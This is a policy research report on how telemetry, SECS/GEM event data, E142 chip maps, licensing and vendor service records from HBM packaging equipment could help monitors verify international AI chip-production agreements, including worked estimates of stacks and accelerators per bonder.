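# Remote diagnostics, software licensing and telemetry in chip packaging equipment as monitoring channels

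## What packaging tools do and what a monitor would want from them

Advanced packaging is the stage of chipmaking that joins several finished chips closely in one unit. Making AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, requires it at two steps. Memory makers use it to build high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of thinned memory chips with vertical wiring between them, and assemblers then use it to place those stacks beside the processor. A few companies make the machines for this work. The machines record their own operation, often connect to the company that sold them, run licensed software, and are listed by serial number in the seller's records.

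Each of these traces could help the monitor of an international AI agreement determine whether a party is packaging AI chips or memory that it should have reported. No such agreement is in force, but the machines and the records already exist. Most of the public evidence concerns lithography scanners, which print circuit patterns on wafers, and metal-cutting machine tools. It may not apply to machines that stack memory.

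### From memory wafer to accelerator

An HBM stack starts as wafers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) count only three HBM producers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Inside the fab, the plant that makes the circuits, the memory maker etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper. These vertical wires stop short of the back of the wafer, so the maker has to remove silicon from that side until the copper shows.

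A 300-millimetre wafer starts about 775 micrometres thick, but a chip for a tall stack ends up a few tens of micrometres thick, thinner than most paper. Silicon that thin bends and cracks, so a temporary bonder first glues the wafer to a stiff carrier, and a grinder then thins the wafer from the back with a diamond wheel. A dicing machine cuts the wafer into separate chips with a blade or a laser.

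Stacking is the delicate part. A bonder picks up a chip, turns it over, lines it up by camera with the one beneath and presses it down. In a thermocompression bonder, heat and force make the solder bumps between the two chips melt and set. Stacking twelve memory chips on a base chip takes twelve such placements. The Dutch company Besi offers a thermocompression bonder, the *Datacon 8800 TC advanced*, for memory stacking among other work. Besi rates it to place a chip within 2 micrometres of its target, press with 3 to 250 newtons, and heat its bonding tool to as much as 420 °C at 200 degrees per second. The operator can set a separate profile for each layer.

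Memory makers finish the joint in different ways. Samsung and Micron have pressed each chip onto an adhesive film. SK Hynix has used the bonder mainly to position the chips, then melted the solder of the whole stack at once. Hybrid bonders join copper directly to copper and insulator to insulator, without solder. A monitor would need to know which process a factory runs, because each process would leave different traces for the same number of finished stacks.

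The memory maker tests the chips before stacking them, because one bad layer ruins the stack, and then tests the finished stack. Good stacks go to the company that assembles the accelerator, where another bonder places the processor and memory side by side on an interposer, a thin slab with dense wiring that connects them. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC calls its version of this process CoWoS, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative at comparable scale or yield.

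| Step | Machine | Main vendors and where they have their headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the wafer to a carrier | Temporary bonder | EV Group (Austria) |
| Thinning | Grinder | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) |
| Cutting into chips | Dicing saw or laser | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) |
| Stacking with solder | Thermocompression bonder | Hanmi Semiconductor, Hanwha Semitech (South Korea); ASMPT, Kulicke and Soffa (Singapore); Besi (Netherlands) |
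| Stacking without solder | Hybrid bonder | Besi (Netherlands); EV Group (Austria), for joining whole wafers |
| Testing | Prober and tester | Tokyo Seimitsu, Advantest (Japan); Teradyne (United States) |
| Placing memory beside the processor | Thermocompression or other chip bonder | ASMPT, Kulicke and Soffa (Singapore); Besi (Netherlands) |

A vendor's headquarters is only a rough guide to which government has leverage over it. ASMPT is run from Singapore but listed in Hong Kong, and Kulicke and Soffa is a company of American origin that trades on Nasdaq. Ownership also affects how useful a vendor's files are, because they are not an independent check on a chipmaker that owns the vendor. Semes, for example, which also makes bonders for HBM, is a subsidiary of Samsung.

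### Why packaging matters to someone checking an agreement

The reason to monitor chip production is that chips are hard to find afterwards. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect computing sites only above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning the computing capacity of 10,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. They take that figure from a single open-source analysis, which assumes that nobody is trying to hide. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container that looks ordinary from the outside. They argue that if every new chip were monitored from the time it left the factory, inspectors would need to search for hidden hardware only once, when the agreement begins.

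Packaging is a good stage at which to detect new chips, because every accelerator that uses HBM passes through it and few sites can do the work at scale. It is also where the parts become recognisable to an inspector. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists large HBM capacity as one of the features that distinguish today's AI chips from others, such as smartphone chips.

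Stockpiles are a less obvious reason to monitor packaging. A party could make memory wafers and processors before an agreement takes effect, store them, and package them later. Inspectors watching its fabs would then see them idle, and the packaging line would be the only part of the supply chain still operating.

That line need not be large. The Besi bonder takes up 1.6 by 1.2 metres of floor, and Besi rates it at up to 1,000 units an hour. If a unit is one placed chip and an accelerator carries eight stacks of twelve memory chips, each accelerator needs 96 placements. At the rated speed, one machine could stack the memory for about ten accelerators an hour. Running all year at a tenth of that speed, it could still stack the memory for about 9,000. For comparison, Scher and colleagues would require a declaration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The arithmetic leaves out scrap, changeovers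 and every other step in the line, so a hidden factory would achieve less per bonder, but it suggests that a monitor cannot ignore even one or two machines.

If inspectors already watch every fab that can make HBM wafers and advanced processors, and the first count missed no stockpiles, a cheat with an undeclared bonder has nothing to package. Packaging data is most useful as a second check on old stocks and on wafers that leave a declared fab under false papers.

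### What the proposals ask for

Researchers have written a good deal about inspecting chip factories and very little about the files of the companies that equip them.

Article VI of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would require monitoring of production from the fabrication of HBM and logic chips through testing, packaging and assembly, and would halt AI chip production at any facility where tracking is not feasible. The draft counts advanced-packaging equipment as AI chip manufacturing equipment. Sales of this equipment between parties to the agreement would need the consensus of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, and sales to states outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. The draft leaves the methods for monitoring a plant to an annex that nobody has yet written. It also calls for several years of sales data from companies that make or sell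 AI chips and servers, naming Nvidia, Huawei and Dell among others, but it does not list toolmakers.

An earlier report from the same institute, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), covers inspection in more detail. It proposes sending inspectors into fabs, installing cameras, interviewing staff and auditing inventories to check that a plant has the capacity it claims and makes nothing unauthorised. Companies would also register key production facilities and document each transfer and storage of components. The proposed tracking extends to EUV lithography machines, the scanners that print the finest circuits, but the report assigns that job to intelligence agencies and an international body and leaves the details to future work.

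Scher and Thiergart rate such inspections as highly feasible within a year, given strong political will. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rate the technological readiness of fab surveillance and inspection only as medium, although Scher worked on both papers. Both teams call their ratings preliminary, and the gap between them suggests that little has been tested. Barnett and colleagues also want to restrict chipmaking equipment and have suppliers help track shipments of AI chips, but they don't propose comparable tracking for the machines that make the chips.

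*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, proposes checking the location and owner of random samples of finished AI chips, from manufacture to destruction. This would expose chips that go missing after a factory has declared them, but not chips from an undeclared line, because they would never enter the sample.

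Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals, including the draft treaty, the 2024 report on inspection and the RAND paper. Six proposals call for tracking chip production, three for inspecting fabs and two for export controls on fab equipment. Their list doesn't include toolmakers' records, but they say that tracking chipmaking equipment alongside the chips would strengthen controls on fabs as smaller amounts of computing become dangerous.

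American export controls already cover some chipmaking equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that these controls depend on someone being able to verify who uses a product, and for what, after the sale, but provide no way to do so. A vendor that still services its machine years later is one of the few outsiders with a reason to know who is using it and for what.

### Four questions, and two uses for the answers

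A monitor would want to know where a bonder or grinder is, whether it is running, what it is making, and whether anyone can stop it.

Location is the most basic information a monitor would want, because an undeclared packaging line needs machines that someone has sold. If a vendor delivered a bonder to a declared plant and inspectors cannot find it there, they have a lead, even if the machine has never transmitted any data. Bonders are small enough to move by lorry, so the delivery address alone is weak evidence of where one is now.

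A machine can be where it should be and still do undeclared work, for example at night. Running hours and production counts would let a monitor compare what the machine did with what its owner reported. The figures would not need to reveal anything about the product.

Finding out what the machine is making is harder. The Besi bonder accepts chips from 2 to 16 millimetres across and can stack them or lay them side by side, so a monitor can't identify the product from the machine's presence and operating hours. A grinder reveals even less, because makers of many other kinds of chip also thin their wafers. The recipe, which is the machine's stored settings of force, temperature and time for a product, would narrow the possibilities, and a stack of a dozen thin chips would strongly suggest HBM. But recipes contain know-how that memory makers compete on, so chipmakers will be reluctant to share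 them.

A network command, a lapsed licence or an undelivered spare part could stop a machine. The public reports of a remote shutdown capability concern lithography scanners, so it is only an inference that packaging tools might have one too.

Monitoring a machine means learning where it is, whether it is running and what it makes, while denial means stopping it. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose includes both. Article VI covers monitoring of production, and Article XV would require a state that withdraws to give up its advanced chipmaking equipment or have it made permanently inoperable. The distinction matters because a false reading may send inspectors on a wasted trip, whereas a false shutdown halts a factory. An owner who fears a shutdown also has good reason to cut the connection that carries the readings. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification mechanisms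 that double as enforcement tools, and suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement. They are writing about AI chips, but the argument also applies to packaging machines.

### Who holds the data today

The chipmaker, the vendor, the vendor's government and the monitor all have a stake in these answers, but some currently know much more than others.

The chipmaker is the company that owns and runs the machine, whether a memory maker, a foundry or a packaging contractor. It holds nearly all the data, including recipes, logs, counts, yields and the customer's name. Some documentation for bonders shows how detailed this data can be. Besi's machine traces process variables as it works and can send its monitoring results to the factory's computers, and Besi sells individual component tracking and production lot management as options. All of this data can stay inside the factory.

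In the ordinary course of business, a vendor knows what it sold, to whom and under which serial number. It learns more when its engineers visit, when a customer orders parts, or when a customer lets it examine the machine over a network. It is far less clear how complete its records are for bonders and grinders than for lithography scanners, which are fewer, more expensive and more dependent on constant service.

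The vendor's government sees export licence applications and customs declarations. For goods it controls, these identify the buyer and the stated purpose at the time of shipment. The government may not learn if the goods later move within the buyer's country.

The monitor has no right to any of this today. It would depend on what an agreement obliges the others to hand over, what inspectors see for themselves, and what national intelligence services choose to share.

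The vendors' locations complicate any such obligation. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the first Executive Council consists of only the United States and China, though it can admit others. The main makers of bonders and grinders are headquartered in Japan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Singapore and Austria, so a request for their files would go through governments that might have no seat on the body making it. Chinese companies also build packaging equipment, and if a chipmaker and its vendor both answer to the government under suspicion, the vendor's records are little more reliable than the chipmaker's own word.

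## What bonders and grinders record about their own work

A chipmaker learns most of what happens on its packaging line from messages that the machines send to a factory computer. The standards for these messages go back to the 1980s. According to SEMI (2024), the industry association that publishes them, every machine for 300-millimetre wafers in a wafer fab now has an interface for sending such messages. Packaging plants have been slower to adopt it. A monitor who wanted running hours or production counts would probably start by asking for a copy of the messages, because they already exist and follow broadly the same rules across manufacturers.

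### The layers of SECS/GEM

SECS/GEM has separate standards for sending a message, for its format and for the behaviour of the machine that sends it. Liu and Li (2023) describe these standards in *Developing a Monitoring System for Wire Bonders*, drawing on their experience writing software that collects the state of wire bonders, older packaging machines that connect a chip to its package with fine wires.

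HSMS (High-Speed SECS Message Services) carries the messages over an ordinary TCP/IP network. It puts a ten-byte header in front of each one, which includes the message number and four bytes that match a reply to its request. The header has no signature field, so nothing in it proves which machine sent the message. It also has no field for the time of day.

SECS-II sets the format and sorts messages by subject into numbered streams of numbered functions. Stream 1 covers the machine's status, stream 5 alarms, stream 6 data collection, stream 7 recipes and stream 12 wafer maps. Engineers write "S6F11" for function 11 of stream 6. A request has an odd function number, and its reply has the next even one. The contents are mostly unlabelled values in an agreed order. On Liu and Li's wire bonders, for example, a reader needs the documentation for that model to know that event 8004 is a change of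 process state.

The Generic Equipment Model (GEM) standard prescribes how a machine reports events and alarms, accepts commands to start and stop, and exchanges recipes with the factory computer. The machine also provides status variables (its present condition), data variables (details of one event) and equipment constants (its settings). Since an April 2023 revision, the standard has also required the machine to supply its serial number and maker's name. A monitor could use these to match a stream of readings to an entry in the vendor's sales records, at least for machines whose software follows the revision.

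The vendor decides which events a machine's GEM software offers, so the list differs from model to model. Liu and Li sorted the events they recognised into green, yellow and red, and put the rest in an "unknown" class until an engineer could look at them. A monitor with data from five makes of bonder would need five sets of event definitions, though the factory computer can request part of each set from the machine itself.

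### One bond, one report

In this example, a factory computer, which the standards call the host, needs a record of every chip a thermocompression bonder places. The message numbers below come from PDF Solutions, an American company that sells software to chip factories, and from the online guide *Message Scenarios*. The readings are illustrative.

The host opens the connection with S1F13, and the bonder accepts with S1F14. The host then sends S2F33, which defines a report as a list of variables: the clock, the recipe name, the layer, the peak force, the peak temperature and the alignment error. It links the report to the event "placement complete" with S2F35 and switches the event on with S2F37. The bonder acknowledges each of these three messages with a zero, meaning "accepted".

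When the bonder presses the seventh chip onto a stack, it sends the message S6F11, which carries the event number and the report's contents: 14:32:07, recipe M12-B, layer 7, 45 newtons, 310 °C, 1.2 micrometres. The host stores the values and confirms receipt with S6F12. A few seconds later, the bonder and host exchange the same pair of messages for layer 8. If the network fails, a bonder with GEM's spooling feature keeps its messages until the host requests them.

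The host receives this data only if it has subscribed to it. An event that nobody has enabled produces no message, and if no report is linked to an event, the message contains only the event's number. A factory's archive therefore contains only what its engineers chose to collect. A monitor who asks for last year's alignment errors may find that nobody recorded them, so an agreement would have to fix the subscriptions in advance. Inspectors could check them later, because the machine keeps its subscriptions through a restart.

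The machine's software also has to define the event. If it doesn't, PDF Solutions advises the factory to ask the vendor to add it, which means new software on the machine. The public specifications of Besi's, ASMPT's and Hanmi's bonders do not list their events. It is a reasonable inference that these bonders can report every placement, since Besi sells component tracking as an option.

Gaps in the record are hard to interpret. If an operator switches off communication on one of Liu and Li's wire bonders, the machine stops responding to the host but may still be bonding. Idle time is also ambiguous. The bonders report running, pausing and waiting for help as separate states, but group everything else under "processing not active", including a finished job, a fatal error and a recent startup. GEM requires every machine to have some model of processing states, so thermocompression bonders should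 report something comparable, but vendors define the states themselves.

In principle, a monitor could have its own connection, since SEMI points out that a GEM interface can serve several hosts at once. But a GEM host can also stop the machine or select a different recipe, so an owner who accepted a monitor as a host would also be giving it that control.

### Maps of where each chip went

Event reports describe what a machine did, and another standard, SEMI E142, covers where the pieces went. It represents a wafer, tray or panel as a map that gives every chip two horizontal coordinates and a vertical one, and it records each transfer from a position on one map to a position on another. Huntley explains in *Traceability and Security across the Supply Chain* that this model can show how a package with several chips was assembled from its parts, and attach the process conditions to each part.

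For an HBM stack, a complete set of such maps would list twelve memory chips at the same horizontal position and different heights, each with the wafer it came from. A monitor could compare those wafer numbers with the ones declared fabs reported, which could help detect the use of old stockpiles and of wafers that left a declared fab under false papers. This is an inference from the standard, and no memory maker has published how it maps its stacks.

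PDF Solutions' *AssemblyOps Datasheet 2026* (2026) describes commercial software that tracks individual chips from wafer to package through E142 maps, even if the chips have no electronic ID. The software connects to more than 160 models of packaging equipment. Besi offers E142 mapping as an option on its thermocompression bonder.

One weak point is the handover from testing to packaging. Sun (2026) explains in *Major Revision Underway for SEMI E142* that the coordinates in wafer test data depend on the test machine and its recipe, and probably do not match those that the packaging machines use. The same chip can therefore have different coordinates in the test and packaging records. SEMI planned to put a standard method for converting between them to a vote in August 2026.

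### Faster data, and data that stay in the machine

GEM was never meant for dense sensor readings. *IC Equipment Communication Standards Struggle As Data Volumes Grow*, in Semiconductor Engineering, puts the current rate at 10 to 20 readings a second, but one of its interviewees says the wafer-fab version can handle at most three. Besi's bonder heats its tool at 200 °C per second, so at three readings a second the temperature would rise almost 70 °C between readings. A bonder could get round this by recording the whole curve itself and attaching it to the event report, since GEM allows a single value to be an array of nearly 17 megabytes. Vendors do not say publicly whether their bonders do this.

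SEMI developed a second channel for such data in the 2000s, called Equipment Data Acquisition (EDA) or Interface A. According to SEMI (2025), wafer fabs came to run both, using GEM to control equipment and EDA to collect large volumes of data. Each EDA user has to prove its identity and then sets its own collection plan, but cannot control the machine or retrieve old data through EDA.

In principle, EDA suits a monitor much better than GEM does, because it would let an outsider read data without being able to interfere. However, it is unclear whether bonders support it. Besi's specification lists SECS/GEM and ordinary file transfer, but not EDA. The next version of the EDA standard, which has better security, is also late. PDF Solutions' *North America Information & Control Committee Winter 2026 Update* (2026) put its publication at late 2026 at the earliest, and by the time of PDF Solutions'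 *North America Information & Control Committee Spring 2026 Update* (2026), the committee had voted down a document that the new version depends on.

The fastest readings stay on the machine unless someone fetches its log files. Semiconductor Engineering's article gives the example of laser power, which some machines log 300 times a second. The chipmaker doesn't necessarily have access to everything. Park, Viswanath and Fuchigami's *Unlocking Equipment Data Potential* describes a standard, SEMI E190, that divides a machine's data into a part the vendor shares with the customer and a part it keeps private. The two sides can negotiate the boundary in each contract. One type of process chamber may expose 5,000 parameters, and advanced fabs actively use less than 30 per cent of what is available. The first supplement to E190 covers etching machines. Its task force is working next on deposition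 tools, which lay down thin films, and on features common to many tools, so any supplement for bonders and grinders would come later.

### Why packaging plants lag behind wafer fabs

Wafer fabs have a common standard because chipmakers wrote the SEMI standards into their equipment purchase contracts when the industry moved to 300-millimetre wafers in the late 1990s. Vendors that did not comply could not sell their machines.

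Packaging plants had no such moment. SEMI's 2024 webinar, subtitled "Taming the Wild West of Semiconductor Backend Manufacturing", lists several reasons. The material changes form several times, from wafer to single chips to strips and trays. There are many products, they change quickly, and people still do much of the work by hand. Some machines are cheap, automation budgets are low, and some vendors do not know the standards well. SEMI says packaging equipment is still expanding from basic GEM to the fuller set of standards that wafer fabs use.

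HBM lines probably have better equipment interfaces than the average packaging line. The three memory makers that run them have large, heavily automated fabs, and a thermocompression bonder is expensive enough to justify a proper interface. Chip Scale Review (2022), a trade magazine, treats SECS/GEM as the basic standard for machines that place chips in advanced packaging. Missing interfaces matter more at small packaging contractors, where a party might prefer to put undeclared work.

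### What each machine can report

Besi's specification is unusually informative about thermocompression bonding. The machine controls each bond by force, height or both, and measures the temperature at the interface. An engineer can set upper and lower limits for any process variable, and the machine stops and raises an alarm if a reading falls outside them. The machine sends the monitoring results over SECS/GEM, but the specification does not make clear whether these are the readings themselves or only a pass or fail. The standard software includes inspection after each bond, which should yield the alignment error. A Besi brochure, *Industry 4.0 Ready*, also lists sensor data, units per hour and mean time between failures, with the caveat that features depend on the product.

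*Thermocompression Bonding with Active Oxide Removal* (Eitan, 2026) gives ASMPT's FIREBIRD bonder a force of 0.1 to 300 newtons in two ranges and a temperature of up to 400 °C. Eitan expects placement error to fall from just under 2 micrometres to less than 0.8 for sixteen-layer stacks. The paper does not list what the machine reports to the factory's host computer. Chip Scale Review gives a partial list for machines of this class, with basic traceability covering the wafer, the substrate, the bonding parameters and the inspection results for all production, in a form that the host can store.

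Public information is scarcest about the equipment a monitor would most need to understand. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes Hanmi as having a near monopoly on bonders for HBM. *HANMI*, the product page of Hanmi's distributor DKSH, mentions four bonding heads, force and heat profiles, and an optional accuracy of 1.5 micrometres, but gives no hourly output or data interface.

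Alarms are the safest records to expect from these machines, because they are part of the GEM standard. According to Cimetrix's *Industry News, Trends and Technology, and Standards Updates*, GEM requires one event when an alarm begins and another when it ends, so a compliant machine can report how long each fault lasted.

A hybrid bonder records different data because it doesn't melt solder. Applied Materials' *Kinex Integrated Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding System* describes a machine, developed with Besi, that cleans the surfaces, activates them with plasma, places the chip and measures the alignment on the spot. It also tracks individual chips and how long they wait between steps. The copper joins later, when heating to 200 to 300 °C makes it expand. Applied Materials lists heating inside the machine as a future plan, which suggests that a separate oven currently does the heating and stores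 the temperature record.

The evidence on grinders is patchy. DISCO's *DGP8760 Operation*, a training syllabus, covers calling up stored settings, correcting the finished thickness and checking the machine's operating status. DISCO offers optional load detection on a newer model to keep the wheel from breaking the wafer. University of Notre Dame's *Disco Grinder User Instructions* include a recipe for one fine wheel that slows the feed in three stages from 0.25 to 0.05 micrometres a second, while the operator watches the spindle's current. Only Cerameric's *DGP8761 Working Instuction*, a third-party guide of uncertain quality, mentions a log file for every run, with thickness and process time. None of these documents lists what a grinder sends over SECS/GEM.

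| Reading | Thermocompression bonder | Hybrid bonder | Grinder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces processed | Documented (Besi) | Documented as tracking of single chips (Applied Materials) | Log of each run, weak source (Cerameric) |
| Force | Documented as a controlled variable (Besi) | No public statement | Optional load detection (DISCO) |
| Temperature | Documented (Besi) | Probably in a separate oven's record | No public statement |
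| Alignment error | Inferred from inspection after bonding | Documented (Applied Materials) | Does not apply |
| Final thickness | Bond height only | No public statement | Operator can correct it (DISCO); logging has only a weak source |
| Alarms | Documented (Besi) | Inferred from GEM | Inferred from GEM |
| Idle time | Inferred from GEM and from wire bonders | Inferred from GEM | Status visible to the operator; reporting inferred |

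### From bonds to accelerators

A count of placements becomes useful once a monitor can convert it into a number of finished products. Multiplying placements per hour by 24 and by the share of the day that the machine works gives placements per day. Dividing that by the number of memory layers in a stack gives stacks per day, and dividing again by the number of stacks on an accelerator gives accelerators per day.

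This estimate uses Besi's maximum rating of 1,000 placements an hour and assumes that the machine is bonding for 80 per cent of the day, somewhat below the uptime of more than 95 per cent that Besi advertises. At that rate, the machine makes 19,200 bonds a day. With twelve memory layers on each base chip, that is 1,600 stacks, enough for 200 accelerators with eight stacks each.

The hourly rate may be too high. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* puts an advanced thermocompression bonder at 500 to 1,000 chips an hour and says the figures vary widely. ASMPT's *FIREBIRD TCB* page gives a handling time of under two seconds, which would allow 1,800 chips an hour if heating and cooling took no time.

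Patel and colleagues estimate the yield of a stack by raising the success rate of one bond to the power of the number of bonds. If 99 per cent of bonds succeed, about 89 per cent of twelve-layer stacks survive, which reduces the 200 accelerators to 177. At 98 per cent, the number falls to 157. The real loss is probably larger, since small defects that would not matter alone add up in a tall stack.

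The choice of product affects the calculation more than yield does. In *Advancements in HBM Process Technology*, an overview from the market research firm TrendForce, Hsu (2025) lists five or six HBM stacks for Nvidia's Hopper generation, eight for Blackwell and Rubin, and eight or twelve for Rubin Ultra.

| Assumptions (80 per cent use, no yield loss) | Bonds a day | Stacks a day | Accelerators a day |
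|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 an hour, 12 layers, 8 stacks | 19,200 | 1,600 | 200 |
| 500 an hour, 12 layers, 8 stacks | 9,600 | 800 | 100 |
| 1,000 an hour, 8 layers, 6 stacks | 19,200 | 2,400 | 400 |
| 1,000 an hour, 16 layers, 12 stacks | 19,200 | 1,200 | 100 |
| 3,000 an hour, positioning only, 12 layers, 8 stacks | 57,600 | 4,800 | 600 |

The last row is for a factory that uses mass reflow, which means setting the layers in place first and joining them afterwards in an oven. Hsu adds the temperatures that would distinguish this from the adhesive-film method, in which the bonder heats every layer above 300 °C. He also describes an advanced version, which SK Hynix uses for twelve layers, where the bonder presses each layer gently at low temperature before the oven joins them.

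Every version takes twelve placements per stack, but the records differ. A monitor who counted only bonds above 300 °C would find 19,200 a day in a factory that uses film and none in one that uses mass reflow, for the same output. The oven's record may not show how many stacks were made, because an oven may count batches instead. If the bonder itself joined the layers with one final press, each stack would take thirteen presses, so 19,200 presses would mean 1,477 stacks. A monitor who divided by twelve would overestimate production by 8 per cent.

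Positioning is also quicker than full bonding. The table's 3,000 an hour is SemiAnalysis's lower figure for ordinary chip placement machines, which are less precise, so an HBM line might reach that rate, but none is known to.

A bonder that stacks memory for 200 accelerators a day finishes enough for sixteen in less than two hours, so a useful record has to be accurate to the hour. Clocks are a common source of error. Semiconductor Engineering's article mentions factories where one program saves local time and another saves universal time. In South Korea the two are nine hours apart, long enough at this rate to stack the memory for 75 accelerators. A monitor who compared a log in universal time with camera footage in local time would see daytime work recorded as night work.

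### Checking bonds against thinned wafers

Every memory chip in a stack came from a wafer that a grinder thinned, so the grinder's count of wafers should be consistent with the bonder's count of chips. A monitor needs the number of usable chips per wafer to compare the two.

Patel and colleagues give SK Hynix's HBM3 a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density, a 16-gigabit chip measures about 100 square millimetres, and a 300-millimetre wafer holds roughly 640 whole chips. The 19,200 bonds a day would use 30 wafers if every chip were good, or 38 assuming a fifth failed the test before stacking. A 24-gigabit chip at the same density would measure 150 square millimetres and raise the wafer counts to 46 and 58, though newer processes pack the bits more tightly.

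So the same bond count is consistent with anything from 30 to 58 wafers. An inspector can remove much of that uncertainty by measuring one chip. Yield is harder to establish because memory makers guard it closely, and the remaining uncertainty of about a fifth could let a small undeclared bonder go undetected. But if the grinder thinned 80 wafers a day and the declared bonders used 38, yield would not explain the difference, and the missing chips would be in storage or on another machine.

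The grinder's record might also reveal the height of the stacks. Patel and colleagues note that the top chip must be much thicker than the others to survive handling, and that its wafer is made without the vertical wiring. A twelve-layer stack takes eleven thin chips and one thick one, so over a month a factory making only such stacks should grind about eleven wafers to the thin setting for every one to the thick setting. The ratio would be seven to one for eight layers and fifteen to one for sixteen. This is deduced from the product's design, and nobody appears to have tried it on real logs. Different yields for the two kinds of wafer would distort the ratio, as would grinding other products on the same machine.

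### Telling HBM from other products

The arithmetic so far assumes that the bonder is making HBM, which a placement count alone cannot show. I-Connect007's *ASMPT Wins New Orders for Nineteen Chip-to-Substrate TCB Tools* reports a sale of thermocompression bonders for attaching logic chips, not memory, to substrates. DKSH names DDR5, ordinary computer memory, alongside HBM as a source of demand for Hanmi's machines. According to ASMPT's *FIREBIRD Series* page, users can reconfigure that bonder in the field for strips, single pieces or whole wafers, so a machine that made logic packages at the last inspection may be stacking memory now.

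A hybrid bonder is currently poor evidence of HBM production. Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026) reports that the technique is in volume production for logic chips, at up to about 2,000 placements an hour. Its use in HBM has been delayed to later generations, because a higher limit on stack height lets HBM4 keep its solder bumps. A busy hybrid bonder today is therefore more likely to be stacking processors. Its records are still worth a monitor's attention because some of those processors are AI accelerators, such as AMD's MI300.

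Stack height separates products much better. Few products other than memory stack twelve or sixteen chips on one spot. The layer count could appear as a layer field in the event report, as the vertical coordinate in an E142 map, or in the recipe, since Besi's machine accepts a separate bond profile for each layer. Eight layers would be a weaker sign, because other kinds of memory also come in stacks. But a rule that flagged only stacks of twelve or more layers would miss eight-layer HBM, which is still good enough for AI. Nvidia's Hopper chips used HBM3, which comes in stacks of eight as well as twelve, and Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to mass-produce eight-layer HBM2 in 2025.

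Chip thickness helps narrow down what a machine is making. For sixteen-layer HBM4, Hsu gives 20 to 25 micrometres per memory chip, with gaps of about 5 micrometres between them. Besi's standard range starts at 50 micrometres, with thinner chips "on request", so a bonder that handles HBM4 chips of that thickness would have needed a special order. The same thickness in a grinder's log is weaker evidence, because DISCO sells a machine for stable grinding below 25 micrometres to any customer with thin wafers. Makers of flash memory also stack many thinned chips in one package, though they usually connect them with wires along the edge. A gauge that touches the top of a wafer on its carrier measures silicon, glue and carrier together, so anyone reading the log has to subtract the glue and carrier to get the thickness of the silicon.

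Recipe settings are the most detailed evidence and the easiest to misread. HBM makers use different joining methods, so one maker's bonder may run above 300 °C and another's well below it, and no single temperature marks HBM. Force depends on the size of the chip and the number of bumps. A dozen nearly identical profiles in a row for chips of the same size would stand out. A recipe's name is worthless as evidence, since the chipmaker can choose any name, and the recipe's contents may be in a binary format that only the vendor can decode. GEM can help a monitor track changes, because a machine that supports recipe management notifies the host whenever an operator creates, edits or deletes a recipe.

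A monitor may not need the recipe. A report with the time, the number of layers and a yes or no for "thinner than 50 micrometres" would identify most HBM stacks. Force and temperature, the settings that memory makers compete on, would stay inside the factory. No vendor advertises such a report, but it would be an ordinary subscription under GEM if the machine already offers those variables.

Products are easier to identify later in the production line. The machine that puts memory beside the processor handles finished stacks, which can be up to 775 micrometres tall under the HBM4 limit, and places several identical ones around a much larger chip. Hardly any other product has a similar placement record. Converting placements into a count of accelerators is also simpler, because eight stacks and their processor make one accelerator, however many layers the stacks contain. Besi's bonder takes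 chips of up to 16 millimetres, which is too small for the largest processors, while Eitan quotes the FIREBIRD's levelling accuracy over 33 millimetres and recommends it for GPUs, the type of processor in most AI accelerators. A monitor can therefore use the chip size limits in specifications to identify which machines could do this final assembly before receiving any readings from them.

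## How tool data reaches the vendor and why chipmakers restrict it

Most of the data a bonder or grinder records stays inside the factory. Some reaches the vendor, which wants it for repairs and for designing the next model, and a monitor might be able to obtain it from the vendor. The chipmaker mainly determines how much the vendor receives, because it owns the network and can block outside access.

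### Three routes to the vendor

Data can reach a vendor through scheduled telemetry, a support session that the chipmaker opens for one fault, or an engineer who visits the machine.

Telemetry software copies readings or log files from the machine at fixed times and sends them to the vendor, whether or not there is a fault. PDF Solutions' remote-access service, secureWISE, includes a scheduler for this purpose. According to the company's *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment*, a vendor can use it to collect log files daily from all its machines worldwide, with nobody logged in. In packaging, ASMPT says that the software on its laser dicing machines records every event and that the company collects this data monthly. Its designers use the data, and customers can ask for maintenance advice based on it. ASMPT does not say whether the files are sent over a network or carried by an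 engineer.

A remote support session starts when a customer asks for help with a problem. ASMPT's specialists can then log in to any of its laser dicing machines, and the company says it solves over 90 per cent of service calls this way. Besi offers remote support for its packaging machines and remote control through VNC, a common program for viewing and operating another computer's screen, though not on every product. The vendor can see a great deal about the machine, but only while the session is open. The owner of an undeclared line could avoid sessions by doing its own repairs.

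Without a remote link to the machine, the vendor has to send an engineer. Burggraaf's *The sudden surge and interest in wafer fab e-Diagnostics* (about 2001) quotes a manager at the test-equipment maker Electroglas who called this a Catch-22. The vendor needs data to fix the fault, but security rules keep the data off the internet, so an engineer travels to the factory to look at it. DISCO's *After-Sales Service* describes visits for installation, repairs and regular maintenance, and a chart for each machine listing all work since installation. Many chipmakers ban USB sticks in the fab, so the engineer may not be able to take log files away, in which case the vendor gets only what the engineer remembers or writes down.

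A networked machine is not necessarily connected to its vendor. DISCO's *Development of a System for Monitoring and Control of Precision Processing Equipment* (2018) describes a concept in which several machines report to an operator's phone or computer when they start, finish or hit an error. All of them are on the customer's own network, and "remote" means outside the clean room. DISCO mentions no link to itself.

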